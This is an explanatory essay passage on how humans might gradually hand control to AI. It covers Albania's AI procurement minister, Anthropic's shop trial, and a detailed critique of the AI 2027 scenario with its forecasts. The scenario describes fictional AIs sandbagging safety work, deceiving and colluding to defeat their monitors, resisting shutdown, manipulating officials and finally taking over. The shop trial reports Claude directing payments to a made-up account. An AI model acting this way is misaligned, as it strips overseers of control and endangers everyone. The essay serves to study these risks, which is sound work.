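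Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough. Executives and officials with obedient AIs still face pressure to replace people, and those who resist lose to those who don't. Taxing AI profits to support the public requires a state that remains willing to do so when it no longer needs the public. Pensioners are already supported without working, but their example is only partly reassuring because they live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. The reply makes the danger credible but not inevitable, and it suggests that people should secure ownership and political rights while employers and governments still need their work.

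*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption in the paper and similar accounts, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political turmoil could well disrupt the investment that AI depends on. An interruption might give people time to change course, although the unemployment or turmoil behind it could be miserable to live through.

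### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanian citizens use the government's online services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), its main task would be to assess bids for public contracts independently and make tenders "100% free of corruption".

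Albanians had good reasons to like the offer. Their country hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission regularly criticises corruption in Albania's public contracts. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Rama said Diella never sleeps, needs no pay and has no personal interests. The opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional.

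People with the formal power to agree did so. A presidential decree authorised Rama to create the virtual ministry, as Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) explains, and parliament approved his cabinet on 18 September. But the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who should be held responsible for them.

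So far there have been few decisions to answer for. ABC Color reported that a year after the appointment, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still couldn't establish what Diella did in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them the project was still in development. In March 2026, Rama had made AI-based procurement a goal for 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports that he later said experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and building the system would come next. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella as essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

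Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the government agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that they accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The agency's director is under house arrest, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for this. Still, the case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument, because although a program doesn't want money, the people who choose its rules and data might.

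In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on tenders alongside Diella. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a plan in which AI will analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a virtual file on every business, so that companies no longer have to gather paperwork for each bid. Rama also said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". Losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is an improvement because a bidder can challenge a decision without having to trust the AI or the agency that runs it.

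The arrangement is still easy to undo. Rama could presumably dismiss Diella, parliament could remove the government, and the Constitutional Court could rule against the appointment. Tenders would carry on much as before because people still run them. That could change once a single system holds every company's file. Rama has also moved tenders out of the ministries and into a central purchasing body, so fewer officials elsewhere will know how to run one. Albania could then be able to cancel the system but unable to manage without it, like the hospital with its scheduling program.

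### An AI shopkeeper

Despite its grand title, Diella has little to do. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which a version of Claude did most of the work of running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in spring 2025, it chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers by message. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, restocked the shelves.

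The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. In a second phase, reported by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still talk them into bad deals.

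Anthropic could close the shop whenever it liked, and its staff could buy their snacks elsewhere. The shop lost money, so no rival had any reason to copy the arrangement, which is the first step of the production web. But those losses are little evidence of how today's much more capable models would do. If an AI could run a shop at twice the usual profit, Anthropic could still close its own without much trouble, but a supermarket chain would find it much harder to give up the software if all its competitors used it.

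## AI 2027: from a trusted assistant to a treaty written by the AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States could hand over control to AI, one decision at a time, between 2027 and 2030, because its government fears what it would lose by giving up its AI during an arms race.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who wrote "The Whispering Earring", rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

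*AI 2027* is a forecast, unlike Critch's and Christiano's stories. Its authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, discarding many drafts. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved. They gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They first wrote a "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control.

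### How OpenBrain comes to depend on its AIs

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI and uses each model to help build the next. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, is a few months behind. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, which strengthens the feeling in Washington that the two countries are in an arms race.

People hand over small decisions first. In 2025, AI assistants ask permission before buying anything. As the assistants become more reliable, people let them make small purchases without asking. By June 2027, OpenBrain is taking advice from Agent-3 on how to allocate its resources and handle the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. Agent-3 is less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

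Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Every copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so they do roughly a year of work each week. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. OpenBrain could check only a narrow range of claims, so outside that range the training rewarded answers that looked honest, whether or not they were. Agent-4 therefore treats the company's rules as a chief executive might treat regulations that get in the way of profit. It wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the team had several hypotheses about what goals this kind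 of training would produce, and picked one for the story.

### Evidence without proof

The first warning comes when Agent-3 tests copies of Agent-4 by adding random noise to them. The noise should make the copies worse at everything, but they get better at some safety research tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose.

Probes, which look for telltale patterns in an AI's internal activity, also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. But some of its work is safety research, which involves both topics, and the probes are prone to false alarms.

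OpenBrain's researchers have also built misaligned models on purpose to test their methods. They find that training wouldn't reliably remove the misalignment and that tests wouldn't reliably reveal it. Agent-4's good test results are therefore very weak evidence that it is aligned, though the experiments don't show that it is misaligned.

The safety team puts all this in a memo. It wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if the successor is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

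In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and leaders in Europe, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but no longer is.

In reality, people might get less warning than this. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, because Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman and they don't know how much effort a real company would put into looking. Agent-4 might also manage to pass its goals to its successor without sabotaging much research or telling many lies.

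### Eight grants

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. This is the first of eight grants in the race ending.

| Date | Who decides | What they are offered | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee | Continued rapid research and a lead over China | The chance to investigate Agent-4 before it designs its successor |
| November 2027 | The Oversight Committee | Profitable products, effective lobbying and victory in the arms race | Close direction of Agent-5 |
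| December 2027 | Senior officials, one by one | The best adviser they have ever had | Their secrets and much of their independent judgment |
| By mid-2028 | OpenBrain and the authorities | New medicines and very fast economic growth | An economy that could manage without Agent-5 |
| 2028 | Military leaders | Weapons to resist anything China could build | Human involvement in military decisions |
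| 2028 | The American and Chinese governments | A faster military build-up | Regulation and human planning in special economic zones |
| 2029 | The same two governments | An end to the arms race | AIs with separate interests, which might have exposed each other |
| 2030 | Governments that the AI has largely captured | Trillions of dollars | The land where people live |

The case for continuing in October has some merit. A pause would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to the people arguing for Agent-4. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and better monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

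OpenBrain then changes its written rules for the model and retrains it slightly, and the warning signs go away. As with Christiano's AI that disables a server, these changes could have fixed the problem or only taught the model to hide it better, and in the story they did the latter.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two people decide the future of humanity on everyone else's behalf. Kokotajlo described the committee to Patel as a deal between the White House and the company, which could have done each other a lot of damage in a public fight. The deal largely leaves out Congress and the courts. Agent-4 runs the company's security and has a strong stake in the vote, so it is slightly odd that it doesn't try to persuade the wavering members. Doing so would make the slowdown ending less likely and the vote less free.

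### The last month of control

Agent-4's main job after the vote is to research its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November.

The company still uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, which has designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring and is far too weak to do it well. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and it is hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent AI. A company could easily make the mistake of dropping the older, more expensive models to save money, even if no AI were scheming against it.

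Agent-5 shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy and presents false evidence that it is safe. The committee is easily persuaded because it has already decided that things are probably fine. It grants the autonomy but leaves the monitoring in place.

By December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours every day. Losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Rivals who use it outperform the few officials who refuse, so one official's refusal mostly removes that official from power, as with the companies in the production web.

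Agent-5 starts to adjust its advice to suit itself. It also arranges political favours, for example by telling one official that a senator might support their agenda in return for help with something else. Within a few months, it knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The date is surprisingly early, since the economy is booming, humans still have the nuclear weapons, and Agent-5 itself thinks humans could probably switch it off if they tried. In August, officials had agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detected something suspicious, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

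The United States loses control while it still has an off switch. By 2028, the officials who would have to decide whether to use it get most of their advice from Agent-5. The arrangement remains technically reversible for some time after December, but it seems unlikely that anyone would reverse it.

### A safety case that is true

By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. It still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always do what it recommends.

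OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that this particular safety case is true. But the safety case doesn't show what Agent-5 would do for its own reasons.

The release goes well. People lose their jobs, but politicians advised by Agent-5 are generous, and the transition is so smooth that people are happy for AI to replace them.

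Agent-5 then convinces American military leaders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises that within a few months it could provide weapons to resist them. The generals are uncomfortable about removing humans from military decisions but do it anyway. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and as each country arms itself, the other's fears become more justified. By now, DeepCent's AI has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have different goals but have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans, so the rivalry that justified the earlier grants is now partly faked.

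To build weapons faster, both countries create special economic zones where AI plans everything and the usual regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come to work there for very high salaries. Agent-5 tells them exactly what to do through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Their position is similar to that of someone wearing the earring, though they are paid and can presumably stop following instructions after work. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

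Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours two reasons why people would allow this. If America didn't build a robot army, China would, and America would lose wars. Even without China, investors who had made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to pay for whatever it built next. His interviewer doubted that it could happen so fast, given regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt new technology. Kokotajlo replied that he expected these obstacles to slow it down enormously, which is why it takes a whole year in the scenario. The team looked at how quickly the United States converted its factories in the Second World War, then guessed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster.

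The factor of five is very speculative. Kokotajlo argued that the best industrialists build much faster than ordinary managers, so there is no sign that humans have reached a limit on building speed. But some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, take time however good the manager is. If the conversion took five years instead of one, people would have longer to notice that something was wrong, though they would still be asking Agent-5 whether anything was wrong.

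### Why people discount the later warnings

After the October vote, the warnings become harder to interpret. In November, weaker AIs read most of Agent-4's research and flag some of its lies as suspicious. When people ask Agent-4 to explain, it gives needlessly confusing answers and pretends the work is too complicated for humans. Some of the work really is, so a confusing answer is only weak evidence that Agent-4 is lying. The safety team sends more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

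In December, a few people notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions against its interests. The evidence is again circumstantial, since Agent-5 may simply think those arguments are bad. People also remember earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes. None of these happened, so they assume the new critics are wrong too.

By 2028, the lack of disasters has become the main argument for trusting Agent-5. Critics object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, and that some of the cases' assumptions look subtly wrong. Others reply that nobody called the safety cases proofs, and that nothing bad has happened so far. The AI safety community becomes a joke, and some of its members admit they were mistaken.

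A year without incident is reassuring only if a misaligned AI would probably have given itself away by then. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-5 is misaligned. If a misaligned AI had a 5% chance of giving itself away each week, a quiet year should reduce the official's estimate to less than 2%. But if it would wait until it was sure of winning, the estimate should stay at 20%. People in the scenario take Agent-5's good behavior as evidence that it is aligned, when it is actually misaligned and waiting.

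Alexander told Patel that people already explain warnings away. He thought that ten years earlier, many would have said they would worry about misalignment if an AI lied to them. Then AIs did lie, but people understood how training had caused it, so it no longer seemed sinister. Alexander admitted to reacting the same way. He expected developers to train away each new fault until the AI made "the last mistake that anyone worries about".

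Patel pointed out that this works in both directions. Some people had feared that an AI would follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, but language models turned out to understand fairly well what people meant. He also doubted that so many AIs could keep a conspiracy going, because one of them would eventually slip up. Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario one of them does slip up and people notice, but they apply a shallow fix because the evidence isn't conclusive and China is close behind.

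Unlike the other reasons for discounting a warning, China's progress is no evidence that Agent-4 is safe. A long record of false alarms, for example, is at least some evidence that the next alarm is false too. The rivalry with China only makes it riskier to take the time to check.

### The pause that America refuses

Chinese diplomats first raise the idea of an arms control treaty in August 2027, without success. In November the General Secretary tries again. DeepCent is now three months behind, and he realises that advanced AI could let the United States overthrow his government. He is also frightened by Chinese safety researchers' case that AI could be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

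A month earlier, the main argument for keeping Agent-4 was that stopping would give China the lead, and that a treaty was too unlikely to rely on. China has now offered a treaty, but the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy instead of reopening the question.

People could also have verified a pause without trusting an AI. In an appendix on verification, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a simple version in which both countries switch off their AI chips and inspectors make sure they stay off. Both sides would probably hide some chips, but a country that secretly kept 5% of its computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Such a pause would be extremely expensive, and over the years it would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. Still, even a pause of a few months would have given the safety team time to investigate Agent-4 before cabinet members began consulting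 its successor every day.

### The agreement of 2029

By 2029, both countries have built enormous arsenals, and the rest of the world is horrified. After much debate, in which AIs assist both sides, they agree to stop the buildup. The AIs propose the most important term, which is that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart will design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for both countries and everyone else to flourish. Each country will then replace its old AI with Consensus-1 under international monitoring.

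This looks like an unusually good treaty. Normally each side worries that the other will sign and then cheat. Under this treaty, the AI that runs each country's factories and weapons would itself act to uphold the agreement, so a government that decided to cheat would have to fight that AI.

Suppose two countries, each with 100 units of strength, have both replaced 30% of their systems with ones that run Consensus-1, and one country tries to back out. It would have 70 units on its side, against the other country's 100 plus the 30 of its own that already run Consensus-1. Cheating becomes less attractive with each chip that either country's inspectors see replaced in their own country. Once most of the systems have been replaced, the new ones would also help find any secret data centres.

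Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this removes the need for trust or goodwill on either side. That seems too strong if one side is much more powerful. In August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, and China has 10%. If strength were proportional to computing power and those shares still held, the United States could back out at the 30% stage and still have the advantage, with 49 units against 31. It would keep that advantage until it had replaced about 43% of its systems, so China would need some American goodwill to get that far.

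The more serious problem is that nobody can inspect Consensus-1's goals. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has replaced Agent-5 with Consensus-1 and that the American and Chinese versions match, but Consensus-1 could still serve neither country. In the story, the replacement does take place and the deal is "a real compromise", but it is between the two misaligned AIs, which would rather not fight each other.

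Imagine two neighbours who hire lawyers to settle a land dispute. The lawyers secretly agree to take the land for themselves, and write a contract in a language that neither neighbour can read. A notary properly checks that both copies are identical and that both neighbours have signed, but the neighbours still lose their land.

The neighbours might feel safe because each has a lawyer who ought to object to anything that favours the other side. Rivalry between the two countries' AIs could have protected people in the same way, because Agent-5 could expose a trick by the Chinese AI, and the Chinese AI understood Agent-5 better than any human did. But this protection depended on the AIs remaining rivals, which they had stopped being in 2028.

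The treaty also works only if somebody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that designing an AI to carry out a treaty is impossible today, but would be easy for anyone who could already align a superintelligence with a set of written rules. The governments believe they have reached that point because the warning signs disappeared in 2027 and nothing has gone wrong since. Their inspectors enforce the agreement carefully, but it depends on OpenBrain's quick fix.

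Strict enforcement makes this mistake harder to correct. If a cautious government had kept an older, better-understood AI in a hidden data centre, Consensus-1 would have grounds under the treaty to find and expose it. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs that designed it and has no rival.

### Permission to build where people live

By late 2029, people realise that they are obsolete. Managers and political leaders still do their jobs, but only as a formality, while others live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but each week without treachery makes people more confident that it won't happen.

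In early 2030, the robot economy runs out of space in its zones and the parts of the ocean it has taken over, and Consensus-1 asks to expand into areas where people live. The pollution and crowding might once have provoked resistance, but trillions of dollars are now at stake and Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media, so it gets permission with little trouble. It builds around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

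Later in the scenario, Earth is full of laboratories and data centres, in line with Agent-4's preference for research. It also contains bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in something like offices, watch readouts of what is happening and excitedly approve of everything.

### Consent, deceit and force

All eight grants are approved by people with the authority to approve them. The committee members who vote in October 2027 probably give the best-informed consent, because they have heard the safety team's case and know that they are taking a risk. The later decisions matter more, but the people who make them understand less, since most of their information comes from Agent-5. By 2030, permission is close to a formality. The public mostly just receives the benefits. The scenario reports a clear majority view about what to do only once, in favour of talks with China, and the President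 ignores it.

Agent-4 begins deceiving people before the first vote, hiding some of its research and deliberately doing badly at work that might expose it. Later grants of power depend much more on deceit. Officials would hardly have given Agent-5 control of weapons if they had known that its purpose was to make the world safe for Agent-4. In the scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, humans lose control more through competition than through lying. A good lie detector for AIs might prevent AI 2027's race ending, but it would do less to prevent those scenarios.

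Force plays little part in AI 2027 until 2030. Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. People lose control well before the killing starts, so a reader who finds the biological weapons far-fetched could remove them from the plot and still have a takeover, since the weapons only determine whether people survive it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, which many readers doubt. Agent-5 is instead extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. They argue that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is convincing for some of the decisions. For example, the President refuses China's proposed pause because OpenBrain's leaders tell him that America is winning, and the committee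 already wants to beat China.

Unlike a typical lobbyist, Agent-5 designs its client's monitoring system and produces the evidence that Agent-5 can be trusted. Agent-4 was already running OpenBrain's security when the committee met to decide whether Agent-4 was safe. Giving those jobs to people or to an unrelated AI would be slower and more expensive, but it would probably protect officials better than teaching them to resist a persuasive chatbot.

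## How likely the AI 2027 path is judged to be

People who reject one part of *AI 2027* often accept another. Someone may expect superintelligence in 2045 but still think officials will defer to it, or expect it in 2028 but think it will be safe. It is better to judge the parts of the scenario separately, because a single verdict would hide these differences.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government. They filled in the rest with details they knew were individually unlikely. They also avoided picking the most likely event every time, because the result would have been too calm. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 77% chance of happening at least once in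 four years (1 − 0.97^48 ≈ 0.77).

### The date in the title

The AI 2027 team was never confident about 2027, though many readers took the title to mean that it was. When the team published the scenario in April 2025, it considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander answered "Sort of no" when addressing whether the team really expected things to move this fast.

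The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the *Guardian* and others overstated how much the AI 2027 authors' forecasts had changed by comparing their old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

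### What was wrong with the timeline model

AI 2027 came with a mathematical model to support its dates, but the model turned out to have serious faults. One version relied on estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length had been doubling regularly, and AI 2027 suggested that the doublings might speed up.

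In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, partly because of this accelerating curve. If the current doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months (5 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), after which AI can do tasks of any length. The date is the same whether today's AI can handle a two-minute task or a two-hour one, so it depends mostly on the assumed acceleration.

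titotal also showed that a graph the authors had posted online didn't represent what their model typically predicted. The authors agreed, apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. They still thought that some acceleration was likely, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have to break any steady trend. Lifland's median for AGI moved back to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. He told AXRP that titotal had made some good points but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

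titotal was right about the model, but its faults did less damage to the forecasts than one might expect, because the authors hadn't fully trusted it. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, while the model gave December 2028.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model in December, put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the old model had. The change came mostly from better modelling and less from new evidence about AI. The old model had assumed that research never gets harder, so if AI doubled researchers' productivity, progress would stay twice as fast forever. It had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

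### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI 2027 forecasters now use a milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence is a much higher bar. They define it as AI whose lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI |
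|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (for a slightly harder milestone) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

All the dates are medians. The forecast dates moved earlier in April because AI had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

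In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule. By August, it put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, and its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

In August the authors compared three ways of estimating when coding would be fully automated, based on METR's task lengths, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates. For the third, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He expected this gain to double every five months, and full automation to correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives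 a date of spring 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the inputs. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029. With a doubling time of ten months and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the date is early 2030. The three methods agree, which is reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

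The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so they are not quite forecasts of what will happen.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) gives an outside estimate of slightly under 30% for the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, about double the previous figure. Much of the increase came from AI performance on large programming tasks with easily checked results, where Christiano's argument about measurable goals would predict the fastest progress.

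### How long people would have to react

How long AI takes to go from being able to automate coding to being superintelligent matters more for a handover than when it can first automate coding. In *AI 2027* this step takes less than a year, so the Oversight Committee has only weeks to decide what to do about Agent-4.

In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance of less than three years. Kokotajlo's median was about one year. Very fast progress is somewhat less likely in the August model, because it includes the time needed to train new AI models after each improvement in software. The pace in the story is therefore believable, but faster than Lifland, one of its main authors, expects.

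A slower change would give the safety team more time to investigate and governments more time to negotiate. It would also give officials more time to become dependent on their AI advisers, so an extra year would help only if people used it to check the AI.

### Whether the AI would be misaligned

The forecast is much less developed on alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the team assumed misalignment mainly because that was its median view at the start, and that he was generally confused about the chance of alignment going well. The team listed several kinds of goal that training might produce and chose one for the plot. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to Agent-4's kind of goal, in which the AI comes to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake.

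That low number weakens the scenario less than it seems to, because many other goals would also give an AI reason to gain influence and avoid shutdown. The scenario fails if training produces an AI that does what its makers intended, and nobody on the team had a model for estimating how likely that is.

The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, also asked why Agent-4 succeeds in aligning Agent-5 almost at the first attempt when humans find it so hard to align an AI. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could, and deliberately slows other research to gain time. Passing on goals that an AI already has might also be easier than giving it new ones. This answer is reasonable, but it requires alignment to be too hard for people in 2027 and easy enough for an AI only slightly later.

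Agent-4's decision to stay at OpenBrain is easier to defend. Lifland argued that an escaped AI would have few chips while the AIs still inside the companies kept improving, and that people would unite against it if they noticed. An AI that stays and makes itself useful may soon advise the company and then the government. If this is right, a misaligned AI would often prefer a handover by agreement to an escape.

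### Whether AI could persuade officials

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario only needs an AI as persuasive as a typical lobbyist. AI may already be more persuasive than that in written conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective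 as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An official who reads an AI's advice all day would get the full effect, but one who only hears it in meetings might not.

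*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

Agent-5's everyday work for officials resembles the covert experiment, because they talk to it for hours on many subjects while it quietly adjusts its advice to serve its own aims. The experiment suggests that this would change their minds very little. But Agent-5 gains its most important powers by arguing for them openly. It shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, and it tells generals that they need new weapons to resist China. These arguments are more like the open conversation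 and the debates that AI won against champions.

Whether persuasion shifts opinion by one point or 21 could easily decide a close vote. If each member of a committee of ten independently had a 50% chance of voting to give the AI more autonomy, and six votes were needed, the proposal would have a 38% chance of passing. Adding one percentage point to each member's probability would raise that to 40%, while adding 21 points would raise it to 87%. This example shows only how much the size of the effect matters, because a point on an opinion scale isn't the same as a point of probability, and real committee members influence each other.

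Officials should be harder to persuade than the public, because they know more and have advisers and rivals who will argue back. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. However, Agent-5 also supplies most of the facts that officials would use to check its arguments, and neither experiment tested that situation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that a misaligned AI might persuade its own auditors.

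### Whether anyone would act on the warnings

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee sees evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and keeps using it. OpenAI was more cautious in September 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

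This is good evidence that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. The leading American companies had been within about two months of each other early in the year, so OpenAI was taking a commercial risk. But a company can hold back a release and still use the model internally, and giving up that internal use is harder. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4 when the committee votes, and the danger comes from using it inside the company for research and security.

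The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. As with OpenBrain's quick retraining of Agent-4, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or only trained the newer model to do better on the tests.

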